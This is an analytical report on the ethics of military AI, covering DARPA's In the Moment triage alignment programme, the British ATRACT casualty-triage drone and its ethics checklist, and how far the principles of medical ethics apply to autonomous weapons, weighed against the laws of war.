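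Models' priorities differed widely when nobody specified any. Capable models generally changed their decisions when given a ratio, but the Claude models changed theirs less than instructed, and the smallest models without reasoning hardly changed theirs at all. An army that deployed a model without checking its priorities would be accepting ones that nobody had chosen.

One advantage of this approach over copying a medic is that doctors and hospital managers can openly debate the right ratio, set it and test whether the software follows it. But the main analysis left out 384 cases in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed emergency care immediately. In the Moment mostly concerns cases like those, and a single ratio cannot determine which of two dying patients a medic should treat first.

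### A preference the law forbids

Some of the priorities that researchers have taught these systems conflict with the laws of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers on both sides, and allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. If a medic finds a comrade with a broken arm and an enemy prisoner bleeding to death, the medic must treat the prisoner first. An AI that copied a medic with a very strong affiliation focus might treat the comrade first.

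Experienced medics might well disagree about what they would do in this case, especially if the prisoner had just shot at them, but the law already settles the question. The case therefore does not fit DARPA's idea of a difficult decision, and disagreement among experts does not by itself show that every answer is acceptable.

In the British trials, the questions about affiliation involved patients with comparable injuries. This makes the conflict less serious, because nobody with a more urgent wound has to wait. But belonging to the medic's unit is still not a medical reason for going first, and favouring one's own unit is hard to reconcile with justice, one of the four principles of biomedical ethics. A neutral rule, such as treating the nearest patient first, would avoid the problem.

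Merit focus raises the same difficulty. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a scenario in which a car hits a thief and a person who tried to stop him, injuring the thief more severely. The unaligned model treated the thief first because of his injuries, but it treated the other person first after researchers told it to value moral merit. If the thief were a wounded enemy soldier, that change would make a lawful decision unlawful. The other two attributes McVay and colleagues tested are less troubling, because a medic who takes cover from gunfire or looks for more casualties is not ranking patients by who they are.

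Pressure to triage by something other than medical urgency may grow. The Simons Center describes proposals to change the Army's triage priorities for large-scale combat, in which enemies would contest several domains at once and medical resources would be scarce. Any new priorities that put a soldier's usefulness ahead of medical urgency would face the same legal objection.

The programme comes closest to an answer when Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised software may amplify a user's biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority if the user cares strongly about quality of life. They propose that personalisation should complement official medical doctrine without overriding it. They do not explain how the software would enforce this, or discuss the Geneva rule.

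With Kitware's later method, designers could fairly easily fix the target for affiliation focus at its lowest level for every user and let medics adjust only lawful preferences, such as when to search for more casualties. Researchers would still have good reason to measure affiliation focus, because they need to know about a bias before they can keep it out of the software.

The drawback is that some medics would then be using a machine whose treatment priorities differed from their own, and if the programme's hypothesis is right, they would be less willing to delegate to it. The weak correlation with trust suggests that this effect might be small. But the 85 per cent preference suggests that many medics would choose a version that reflected their loyalties over the restricted one if they could, so the army should not leave that choice to them.

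DARPA did plan for a way to set such limits. It gave the programme a separate team for policy, law and ethics, and asked that team to draft a model for certifying triage algorithms, including how to test them. One test could present the same two wounds several times while swapping which patient was the comrade and which the prisoner. The software would fail if the swap changed the order of treatment.

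## The ATRACT triage drone: medical ethics in a military system

British researchers are developing a drone that looks for wounded soldiers and helps a medic decide whom to treat first. The team leaves triage decisions to the medic, whereas DARPA's In the Moment programme asked for software that could make them by itself. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team is trying to build ethical principles into the design from the start.

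ATRACT stands for "A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage". Edge Hill University leads the project, with partners at Brighton, Loughborough and Portsmouth. The University of Brighton says the project has more than £850,000 in public funding and will finish in 2026.

British and American forces have long tried to get casualties to hospital within a "golden hour", usually by helicopter. In Ukraine, cheap and accurate shoulder-launched missiles have made these flights much more dangerous. Medics may therefore have to give more care near the fighting. The team wants to help them in the first ten minutes after an injury and reduce the time they spend exposed to enemy fire.

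### One casualty, from wound to treatment

Suppose shellfire wounds three soldiers on patrol. One of them, a corporal, is behind a wall 200 metres from the medic and bleeding from the arm. The table shows his case at each stage of the workflow, combining the design in Lee and colleagues' paper with the prototype described in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | What the machine does | What people decide |
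|---|---|---|
| Launch | Waits | Whether they need the drone, and whether flying it would attract enemy fire |
| Search | Finds people in the camera images and locates the corporal | Nothing |
| Vital signs | Transmits his heart rate, breathing, posture and movement from a sensor strapped to his chest | Nothing |
| Assessment | Combines the video with the readings and rates his injury low, mild or severe | Whether to accept the rating, reject it or repeat the assessment |
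| Treatment | Shows the medic the ratings and locations | Whom to treat first, how to treat them and whether to evacuate them |
| Review | Keeps a record of the data and software behind each rating | Whether the ratings were right and what needs to change |

The medic has full authority over treatment, but can only reject ratings that the drone has produced. If a tree hides the third soldier from the camera, the medic has no rating to reject. Davidovic's commander had a similar problem, because the machine had already selected the evidence. The medic can at least go and look, though the drone is meant to reduce the need for this.

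### The principles and the checklist

The team's starting point is a set of five principles in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which apply to all British military AI, from office software to weapons:

- *human-centricity*: developers must consider the effects on everyone involved, including civilians and the targets of military action;
- *responsibility*: particular people must be accountable for the system's results and have defined means of controlling it;
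- *understanding*: the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role;
- *bias and harm mitigation*: those responsible must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them;
- *reliability*: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, sat on the panel that advised the ministry on these principles. So did Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that introduced "meaningful human control". The panel had no part in the ministry's policy on autonomous weapons.

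The ministry's principles contain little about medicine, so the ATRACT team added the four principles of biomedical ethics, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard. *Beneficence* requires the developers to show that the drone benefits patients. *Non-maleficence* (avoiding harm) includes not revealing the medic's position to the enemy. The team applies *respect for autonomy* mainly to the medic, not the patient. Under *justice*, the drone must not discriminate by race, sex or age, and a badly wounded civilian should take priority over a lightly wounded ally.

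These principles can conflict. Flying the drone lower may give the medic a better view of the corporal's wound but also reveal the corporal's position to the enemy. A checklist can remind people to consider both, but someone still has to decide whether to fly lower.

*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, groups the requirements under eight headings: the ministry's five principles, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Respect for autonomy has no separate heading, but some of its content appears under human-centricity.

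Developers complete the checklist in two stages. They first fill in a short form, marking each heading "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable". They then write detailed answers that explain their reasoning and leave a record for auditors. The second stage is meant to keep developers from merely ticking boxes.

The short form is a weak test by itself, because "yes" means that the team has completed a section, not that the drone has passed. Some requirements are also harder to check than others. An inspector can establish whether the drone has a lethal autonomous mode, which the checklist forbids, much more easily than whether its users "respect human dignity".

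The Ministry of Defence has a similar process. According to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), every team that develops or uses AI must assess its ethical risks, and the ministry's toolkit for this also begins with a short screening.

### Turning explicability into a test

Lee and colleagues use "explicability" to mean that people can trace how the system reached a recommendation, understand it and judge whether it was justified. They say medics must likewise be able to explain why they followed or ignored the drone's advice.

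The checklist makes this more specific. Developers must document their data, algorithms and training methods, and reviewers must be able to find out which data and which model or rule produced a recommendation. Recommendations must also be "explainable to the users". A tester still can't measure this last requirement, because it doesn't specify which users must understand the recommendation, in what conditions, or how well.

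Usability engineering offers a way to fill in these details. Engineers first describe who will use the system, where, under how much time pressure, and what happens if it fails. They then measure how effectively and efficiently those users achieve a particular goal, and how satisfied they are. Lee and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for the time needed to triage casualties, the accuracy of the drone's support for different wounds, and the medic's workload. They do not propose any numbers. A finished requirement for explicability might have three parts:

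- in a simulated night attack with six casualties, at least 18 of 20 trained medics can say within ten seconds which readings led to a rating;
- when a loose chest strap has caused a wrong rating, at least 18 of the 20 notice and reject it;
- for every rating, an auditor can retrieve the video, the readings and the version of the software that produced it.

The loose strap is the most important part of this test, because a medic can repeat an explanation perfectly and still follow bad advice. A display showing "severe: heart rate 140" is of little use to a medic who cannot tell whether the sensor is working.

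The right thresholds will depend on the situation. Lee and colleagues note that losing five of ten casualties might be a poor result in a fairly safe place, while saving one of ten under fire might be a success. They therefore leave the final decision about using the drone to ethical judgement instead of relying on engineering tests alone. That is reasonable, but the army should set thresholds for each kind of situation before testing. Otherwise, it could excuse almost any result by blaming difficult conditions.

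### Rules borrowed from weapons

Much of ATRACT's ethical framework comes from the debate about weapons. Lee and colleagues promise meaningful human control even though their drone is not a weapon, because its mistakes could still lead to deaths. They also limit the drone to "Autonomy Level 3", meaning it supports decisions without taking them over. Level 3 means something different on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale for weapons, so the description is more useful than the number. The checklist requires a map of who is responsible for what, from the developers to the medics, and a design that outside auditors can inspect.

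The ATRACT team is stricter about triage than the Ministry of Defence is about weapons. The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. *JSP 936*, its directive on AI, describes such involvement as the way people exercise meaningful human control. This involvement can consist of setting limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. In ATRACT, a medic makes every triage decision. This adds relatively little delay, since somebody has to reach the casualty before treatment can begin.

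A weapon can usually protect civilians by holding fire when its target is uncertain, as Arkin's governor was supposed to do. This approach does not carry over well to triage, because a casualty may die if the drone reports nothing and nobody comes. When the drone finds someone it cannot assess, it should report that, so that the medic knows to investigate.

The ministry's ethics panel discussed related problems in December 2025, with Lee attending. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members wanted more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI and to ways for people to disagree with a machine. They also discussed how to keep track of the many small decisions that different AI systems influence. For ATRACT, a useful record would include each time a medic rejected a rating and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. A medic who never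 rejects a rating may have an excellent drone or may be showing automation bias, and the only way to tell is to compare the ratings with the patients' actual injuries.

### When a medical drone starts finding targets

The camera that a drone uses to find wounded soldiers could also spot an enemy machine-gunner, and the drone's operators could send that location to an artillery battery as easily as to a medic. Lee and colleagues call this gradual departure from a system's original purpose mission drift. One of their examples is Spot, a robot dog that Boston Dynamics designed for hazardous inspections. It had no built-in limits restricting it to that job, and police later used it on routine patrols.

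Mission drift is especially serious for medical equipment because the equipment can lose its legal protection. The laws of war give special protection to the wounded, medical staff, medical units and medical transports. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, stresses that this protection is significant but not absolute. It covers only staff and facilities that belong to, or are authorised by, a party to the conflict and remain under its control. Other civilian hospitals and doctors still have the general protection all civilians have.

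A medical unit can lose its special protection if people use it, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as passing on the locations of targets. Under the First Geneva Convention, the protection normally ends only after the other side has given a warning, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and the unit has ignored it.

It is unclear whether a triage drone has this protection. An ICRC (2022) blog post raised the question of whether small drones carrying medical supplies can count as medical transports, but ATRACT's drone mainly carries a camera and communications equipment. Rego, in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, argues that medical drones deserve protection if they carry a distinctive emblem and do only medical work. He also wants their operators to take no part in attacks or reconnaissance. But he acknowledges that even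 a drone flown with peaceful intentions gathers reconnaissance.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids using medical aircraft to collect or transmit intelligence. It also forbids using them to search for the wounded near enemy forces unless the enemy has agreed beforehand. If small drones count as medical aircraft, ATRACT's drone would need such an agreement to search near the front as a protected aircraft. The army could instead fly it without claiming protection and accept that the enemy may shoot it down. That would be better than putting a red cross on a drone that also helps to find targets, which would give the enemy a reason to distrust real ambulances.

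One question on the checklist is whether the drone can make medics aware of their surroundings without becoming an intelligence source. This will be hard, because the team wants the display to show how dangerous an area is. A warning about a machine gun could save the medic's life but also help a mortar crew aim.

Restricting who receives the information is therefore likely to be more useful than restricting what the camera sees. The drone could send its pictures only to medics and medical headquarters, with no function for forwarding coordinates to anyone else. Deleting footage of everyone except the casualties would restrict the information further but make auditing harder. Developers following the checklist have to count the drone's misses, and they can't find a wounded soldier the drone overlooked if the software has deleted the footage of him. Independent medical auditors could hold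 the footage instead.

### Hard stops and a medic's discretion

Lee and colleagues want developers to build some ethical limits into the software, and recommend combining fixed rules with learned behaviour. A fixed rule might make the drone stop at the edge of a permitted area. Learned behaviour comes from training data, as when software learns to recognise an injury from how somebody moves. It can cope with situations nobody wrote a rule for, but can also pick up faults in the data. Under the team's recommendation, fixed "hard stops" would set the limits the drone must never cross, and learned behaviour would operate within them.

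They illustrate this with Amazon warehouse robots that, by their account, failed to detect workers in reflective vests. A fixed rule to slow down whenever the robot's detector had low confidence about whether a person was nearby might have protected the workers. But if the detector had wrongly reported an empty aisle with high confidence, the rule would not have applied and the robot would have kept going. A boundary on a map is a more dependable hard stop because it does not rely on learned recognition.

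One of the hard stops Lee and colleagues propose is a set of "non-overridable casualty priority rules". They worry that an enemy who had cloned a commander's voice might order the drone to ignore badly wounded soldiers or fly away from them. Under their proposal, the drone would authenticate every command and follow its priority rules whatever orders it received.

But they also say that clinicians need to be able to adapt to the tactical situation and the resources available, and their checklist requires that medics be able to override the system. Suppose a rule always puts the most severe injury first, and a private has a worse wound than a corporal but is across a road that a sniper is watching. The medic could stop the corporal's bleeding, but following the rule may mean being shot before treating either soldier. A medic with very few supplies may also have to leave a patient who is almost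 certain to die in order to help two who could live.

Most of this conflict disappears if the rules govern the drone's list but not the medic's decisions. Nobody could hide the private or move him down the list by radio, but the medic could treat patients in any order and record the reason afterwards. Lee and colleagues don't make this distinction explicitly, but it fits their insistence that the drone only provides support.

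Developers would still have to decide which rules to fix in advance. The clearest candidates are rules where the law leaves no choice, such as ignoring which side a casualty is on. Medical priorities are harder to settle. *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones* (Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues, 2021) proposed a fixed sequence based on existing research and assessed by experts. It checks for major bleeding, then whether the person can walk, then consciousness and signs of life, and assigns a colour-coded priority. A medic could learn this sequence and predict what the drone would do. But the sequence ranks people by what is visible from the air, so a medic who has examined the patient needs to be able to correct the result.

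### Whose autonomy?

In ordinary medicine, respect for autonomy gives patients a say in what happens to them, such as the right to refuse an operation after a doctor has explained it. Lee and colleagues apply the principle mainly to the medic, by calling for outputs that clinicians can understand and oversee. This is worth having, but it doesn't protect the patient's autonomy, because the medic could fully control the drone without anyone asking the corporal what he wanted.

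An unconscious casualty cannot make choices, and doctors generally treat people in emergencies without waiting for consent. The corporal is conscious, though, and might tell the medic to help the private first. Soldiers could decide before deployment, in something like an advance care directive, whether the army may keep their medical readings and footage after treatment. Because soldiers may find it hard to refuse a superior, somebody outside their chain of command should ask them.

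The checklist partly addresses this. It calls for procedures to help casualties understand how AI is involved, and for developers to consider "if or how consent factors into" the system. But it does not specify what should happen if a soldier objects.

Collecting data to train the software also raises a problem of consent. Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to get informed consent from people wounded on a battlefield, who may be unconscious or close to death. Artificial data has drawbacks too, and safeguards on language models stopped the team from using them to generate pictures of wounds.

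Britain may soon have much more real data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data. If that data includes footage of the wounded, few of them are likely to have agreed to its use. There is still a strong argument for using the footage, because a drone trained only on actors may fail people who are really wounded. Independent reviewers could at least check that developers need the footage, remove identifying details and use it only for medical systems.

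### Results from the prototype

The drone had not reached testing when Lee and colleagues published their paper in February 2026. Ahmad and colleagues reported some results in May. They had school cadets, with written consent, act out four injuries or signs of injury: a wounded arm, a wounded head, a limp, and walking followed by collapse. The cadets also crawled and ran as if uninjured. A small commercial drone filmed them while chest sensors recorded their vital signs.

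The software cut out a separate video of each cadet. One neural network analysed the movement in the video and another analysed the sensor readings. The system combined their outputs to identify which of the six actions the cadet was performing.

Since the cadets were healthy, the researchers altered some of their readings using a model trained on records from more than 90 intensive-care patients. They matched the arm injury to patients with bleeding, the head injury to those with brain injuries and the collapse to those with cardiac arrest. This was a clever way to avoid collecting data from wounded soldiers, but it meant the software learned the researchers' idea of what those soldiers' vital signs would look like. If the researchers altered the test recordings too, the readings would also have partly revealed the correct answer to the software.

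The system's best accuracy was 85.7 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for video alone. These figures are six sevenths and five sevenths, and almost all the other accuracy figures in the paper are also whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that the test contained only about seven recordings. If so, the improvement was one more correct answer. Six correct answers out of seven are statistically compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 42 and 99.6 per cent.

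Identifying these actions also falls short of triage. The system counts crawling as a sign that someone is uninjured, though a soldier with a shattered leg may only be able to crawl. None of the six actions covers a person who lies still throughout, such as an unconscious soldier, who may need help most urgently.

The researchers got some use out of explicability by making heat maps that showed which parts of an image influenced the software. They found that their network was partly responding to the background when it judged arm injuries, the same fault as in the wolf detector that relied on snow. These maps help developers find mistakes, but a medic under fire would probably need something simpler.

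The chest sensors raise a problem of justice. An army can give them to its own soldiers, but enemy soldiers and civilians will not be wearing them. The drone would have to assess a badly wounded civilian from video alone, but would have more evidence about a lightly wounded ally. It could therefore favour that army's soldiers even if nobody had programmed it to. Testers should compare its accuracy for people with and without sensors, and the display should warn medics when a rating is based only on video.

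Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the system is still of limited use on a battlefield. They plan to collect more data, add thermal cameras and connect the software more closely to medics' decisions. Edge Hill University's original project description included field-testing, but the May paper reports no trial with medics. The whole design depends on medics catching the drone's mistakes, and the paper provides no evidence on whether they would.

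## Applying medical ethics principles to weapons

The ATRACT team could borrow from medical ethics fairly easily because its drone is meant to help the wounded, whereas a weapon is meant to injure people or destroy things. Beauchamp and Childress popularised their four principles in 1979 to resolve problems in medicine. The clinical definitions in *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics for language models, are mostly about what doctors owe their patients, and the people a weapon is used against are not the attacker's patients.

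To see how much of each principle still applies to weapons, suppose an army is defending a town of 20,000 people against enemy self-propelled guns. Between shots, the crews hide the guns in farmland beside a village where most residents have stayed. The army sends a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles while searching for a target. It searches for up to 30 minutes, compares each vehicle its camera detects with stored images of the guns, and dives on a match without human approval.

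### Who benefits

Beneficence requires doctors to act in the patient's best interest. An operation may be dangerous, but the person at risk is usually the one who stands to gain. The munition benefits the town's residents if it stops the shelling, but it may kill the gun crews, and it puts the villagers at risk for other people's safety. The nearest medical case is probably a living kidney donor, who has an operation for somebody else's benefit, but surgeons operate on donors only with their consent.

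Widening the principle of beneficence does not help much. *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2020) defines it as "providing benefits for society as a whole". The munition might pass that test, but the gun crews could say the same of their shelling if they believe in their cause. Just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when and how people may fight, has separate tests for going to war, such as just cause and last resort, but an officer launching one munition cannot settle whether the war is just.

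Medicine adds the useful habit of comparing a treatment with the alternatives, including doing nothing. If the army had a radar that traces shells back to the gun that fired them, a person could choose the target. The autonomous munition would then have to do better than artillery aimed with that radar, counting the harm each would do to villagers.

### What "avoid harm" can mean

If non-maleficence forbids harming anyone, it forbids all lethal weapons. If it forbids any risk to civilians, the army could hardly attack the guns, and the town's civilians would keep dying. To govern a weapon, the principle would have to forbid only unnecessary or excessive harm. That reading is close to the clinical definition, but just war theory already covers it by requiring necessity as well as distinction and proportionality. In *Ethics of War AI*, Klugman describes necessity as choosing the least harmful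 means of achieving a military objective.

Philosophers also apply the doctrine of double effect to medicine and war. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if that effect is neither the aim of the act nor the means to that aim, and the good effect is important enough. Under this doctrine, a doctor may give a dying patient strong painkillers that might shorten the patient's life, and a commander may attack a gun knowing that fragments might hit a farmhouse. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) stress in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* that necessity, proportionality and a duty of care make this permission very narrow in war.

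Just war theory justifies killing the gun crew on the ground that they are combatants. Double effect does not justify it, because the commander means to attack them. Medicine has no category of people whom a professional may deliberately harm because of the side they are on, so non-maleficence cannot replace the principle of distinction.

A weapon that finds its own targets also makes the duty of care more important. At launch, the commander knows only that the weapon's half-hour search might end near a house or a tractor. Even a careless commander could truthfully say he never intended to hit a farmer, so the test is whether he restricted the search to fields away from houses and chose an hour when farmers were unlikely to be out.

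### Whose autonomy is at stake

The gun crew has nothing like a patient's right to refuse treatment, but the laws of war do protect its choice to surrender. If the munition cannot recognise surrender, the crew loses that choice for as long as the search lasts. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, but it is in the air for perhaps a minute.

The villagers cannot refuse the attack as a patient can refuse an operation. They can usually get at most a warning, which the laws of war already require when an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning to stay indoors between two and three in the morning would help the villagers but might also alert the gun crews. Informed consent requires that the patient has understood the information, and this is a good test for warnings too. A leaflet in a language the villagers cannot read would not meet it.

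Taddeo and colleagues apply the principle of autonomy to military personnel, who must be able to contest and override a machine's decision. This ability is valuable, but it helps the villagers only if an operator has time to object on their behalf and is willing to.

### What justice requires

Justice in medicine includes equal treatment and a fair distribution of resources, but the principle of distinction requires unequal treatment, since it allows an attack on the driver of a mobile gun but not on the driver of a tractor. Proportionality limits the total civilian harm but does not directly address who bears it.

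The medical principle of justice also requires attention to whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose developers test an autonomous munition on 1,000 civilian vehicles, 20 of which are old army lorries of the kind that farmers in one district drive. It mistakes ten of the lorries for guns and makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 1 per cent, but the rate for the lorries is 50 per cent. A commander who knew only the overall rate might send the munition to that district, where it is most dangerous to civilians.

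Justice also applies to how soldiers and villagers share risk. A scout could check the fields before the launch but might be shot. Justice requires the army to give a reason for shifting risk from the scout to the village, though it does not determine how much risk the scout should accept.

### Principles for AI in defence

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI by 2019. It cites a review by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who found that many of these lists closely resembled the four medical principles. Floridi's group added a fifth, explicability, which they defined to include knowing who is responsible for a system. A European Commission expert group then proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, leaving out beneficence as a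 separate principle.

Military organisations wrote rather different lists. The US Department of Defense's *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in and out of combat. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and "governable" means that people can disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's list is similar but adds lawfulness.

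The board that drafted the American principles avoided the word "fairness" because of a Pentagon mantra that "fights should not be fair". Taddeo and colleagues object that wanting an advantage over an enemy does not excuse unjust conduct. The board seems to have confused two meanings of the word, since an army can owe civilians fair treatment without owing its enemy an even contest.

Taddeo and colleagues propose five principles of their own:

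- people must justify each use of AI and be able to reverse the decision to use it;
- systems and the processes around them must be just and transparent;
- humans remain morally responsible for the results;
- humans keep meaningful control;
- defence organisations monitor systems throughout their use to make sure they are reliable.

These principles cover support work and cyber operations. Taddeo and colleagues deliberately left weapons for a later stage of their research, so applying their list to the munition goes beyond its intended scope. If the list did apply, the munition would probably fail the requirement for human control, because they require at least a person on the loop who understands the system and can switch it off in time, and they rule out "fire and forget" uses.

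Their account of responsibility is more original. Besides following the chain of command, they would hold everyone in the network that produced a bad outcome responsible, even if nobody was careless. If the munition hit a tractor, those responsible would include the engineers, the testers and the planner as well as the commander. The aim is to give them all a reason to improve the system, not to punish them. That might make the next version safer, but it would not lead to the criminal conviction that Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about losing.

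In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt draw on civilian technology codes instead of medical ethics. They argue that military and civilian AI use similar methods and share risks such as biased data and fatal misrecognition, so similar principles should govern both. Their 11 principles include independent safety certification, explainable decisions and readiness for malfunction. They cite a 2007 accident in which an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers. A weapon that detects a fault in itself might shut down or cut off its firing controls.

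They also argue that a ban on autonomous weapons would discourage work on standards and push development into secret programmes. Their principles do not necessarily require a person in or on the loop at the moment of attack.

Civilian codes can help engineers with testing, recognition and safe failure. But a code for self-driving cars can't help decide who may be killed, because a car that kills somebody has malfunctioned, while a munition that kills a gun crew has worked as intended. Galliott and colleagues' first principle, that a weapon must be socially accepted, also refers to acceptance by the society that uses the weapon, which may not be the society the villagers live in.

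### What health care had to add

Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence*, went in the opposite direction, adapting the American and NATO principles for hospitals. They reason that soldiers and doctors both make quick decisions about life and death, under stress and with the help of protocols. They call their nine principles GREAT PLEA, after the initials. The table shows how they matched these with military lists and guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO).

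| Principle | US military | NATO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governability | Direct match | Direct match | Indirect |
| Reliability | Direct match | Direct match | Indirect |
| Equity | Direct match | Direct match | Direct match |
| Accountability | Indirect | Direct match | Direct match |
| Traceability | Direct match | Direct match | Direct match |
| Privacy | None | None | Indirect |
| Lawfulness | None | Direct match | Indirect |
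| Empathy | None | None | Indirect |
| Autonomy | None | None | Direct match |

The three principles missing from both military lists, privacy, empathy and autonomy, all concern the people a weapon affects. The military principles mostly describe a system that its owner can trust and control. A munition could be reliable, traceable and governable even if the villagers had no say in anything.

Privacy matters for weapons because finding targets often means watching people who are not targets. Israel's Lavender targeting system reportedly gave a score to nearly everyone in Gaza. A munition that films a village for half an hour collects information about the residents, and the army should decide beforehand who may keep that information.

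Empathy is harder to apply to weapons. Oniani and colleagues define it as understanding another person's experiences and emotions, and it is part of why they want people involved in treatment. The munition cannot do this, so empathy depends on its planners, who might realise that villagers who have heard munitions overhead for a week will run when they hear one, and that the software could mistake their running for hostile behaviour.

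The absence of a principle from a list is only modest evidence of a moral gap, though. The American list has no principle of lawfulness, yet the laws of war still bind American forces. The WHO guidance, written for health care, has no direct match for privacy or empathy either. Oniani and colleagues also say that the military principles have proved successful, but their source is a Politico article by Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official. They acknowledge that they offer no detailed way to enforce their own principles.

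### What people value

Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, asked people in an online survey whether the medical principles apply to autonomous weapons. In the 57 complete responses, non-maleficence ranked first, followed by beneficence, justice and autonomy. Autonomy may have ranked last partly because, in a survey about autonomous weapons, respondents could take the word to mean the machine's independence rather than a person's.

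She also interviewed six experts, including Peter Asaro and Michael Horowitz. The 22 values she drew from the interviews included being able to recall a weapon, meaningful human control and a "right to be killed by a person". None of these fits neatly under the four principles. For her first experiment she chose fairness, harm, human dignity and responsibility, the values the experts had emphasised most.

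*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports the main experiments, with 239 Dutch defence staff and 294 civilians recruited online. Everyone read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. The drone attacks a speeding vehicle, killing its four occupants, who appear to be armed, and five children playing near the road. In one version a human operates the drone, and in another it is autonomous. A third version adds that the autonomous drone weighs the options independently. Participants then rated statements about the drone from 0 to 100.

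The defence staff gave the human-operated drone an average of 36 for respecting human dignity, compared with 24 and 28 for the two autonomous versions. They also trusted it more (41 versus 30) and worried about it less (53 versus 67 and 72). The outcome was the same each time, so the difference came from who or what made the decision. The civilians also worried more about the autonomous drones, but rated all three versions about equally on dignity and trust.

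Neither group saw a difference in harm or fairness, the values closest to non-maleficence and justice. The harm result is unsurprising because the same nine people died in every version. But the fairness result suggests that the medical principles may miss what bothered the defence staff, which was closer to dignity, a concern the Red Cross also raises.

Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more, while the civilians blamed the autonomous drones more. In an earlier pilot with 510 people, Verdiesen found that describing a drone as more capable of thinking and setting goals shifted blame from the commander to the drone. An army that advertises its munition as an intelligent hunter might therefore help its officers escape blame.

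These results are exploratory. The defence survey spread by email from about 40 military personnel, and 227 of the 239 respondents were men. The groups ranged from 64 to 96 people, possibly because some dropped out after learning that their story had a human operator. Even a perfect survey could not settle what people ought to value, because it would show only what they do value.

### When the principles conflict

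The philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected in 1990 that the four principles provide no way to decide what to do when they conflict. In the example, beneficence favours launching the munition to protect the town, and non-maleficence favours holding it back to protect the village. A commander could cite whichever principle supported the choice he already preferred.

Defenders of the principles reply that people have to specify and balance them. Specifying means turning a broad principle into a rule for one kind of case, such as "search only fields more than 300 metres from an inhabited house". Balancing means deciding which consideration matters more in a particular case, which might mean allowing a smaller distance while a gun is firing on the town.

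This is a fair description of how doctors work. Mittelstadt says they seldom refer to high-level principles when making decisions, and rely more on institutional policies and precedents. But he adds that people have to justify each step from a principle to a rule separately. Everyone may agree to avoid harm and still disagree about whether 300 metres is enough. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025) similarly argue that military guidance has neglected a crucial step between principles and practice.

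Just war theory also has trouble resolving conflicts between principles, since it has no formula for proportionality. But its principle of distinction forbids deliberately attacking civilians, however much good it would do. None of the four medical principles automatically outranks the others. If an army used them *in place of* distinction, a commander could argue that the benefit to 20,000 townspeople outweighed the wrong of attacking the villagers who were feeding the gun crews. The medical principles are therefore safer as additions to the laws of war than as substitutes.

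### Medicine without the medical profession

Mittelstadt argues more broadly that the principles work in medicine because of the conditions surrounding them. Compared with medicine, he says, AI development lacks a common aim with a duty to put the client first, a long professional history with settled norms, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

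He was writing mainly about private companies. Armies look better on several of these points because they have professional traditions, detailed rules of engagement and military courts, though the contractor who trains the munition's detector may have none of these. But his first point applies to armies and companies alike. Doctors disagree about treatment but share the aim of helping the patient, whereas no officer or engineer has a professional duty to put the villagers' interests first.

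Mittelstadt also reviews evidence that written codes do little by themselves. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on software engineers' decisions. A meta-analysis found that codes affected unethical behaviour only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. He warns that without enforcement, principles may merely provide false assurance. Medical language could make this worse for weapons, because people may extend some of their trust in doctors to a munition.

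Galliott and colleagues accept that principles are not enough and call theirs a guide to action and reflection, not a checklist. They think a good set of principles could at least prevent the most obvious violations. Taddeo and colleagues likewise warn against following principles like an algorithm. These replies are reasonable, but someone else would still have to enforce the principles.

### Borrowing the institutions instead

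Staged trials transfer fairly well from medicine to weapons. Drug developers start with a few volunteers and move to larger groups only if the results justify it. An army could first fly an autonomous munition over an empty range, then among decoy guns, tractors and buses. Next, it could use the munition in the field only to propose targets, and compare those proposals with what people later find was there. The army would let the munition attack by itself only after these trials, and at first only far from any village.

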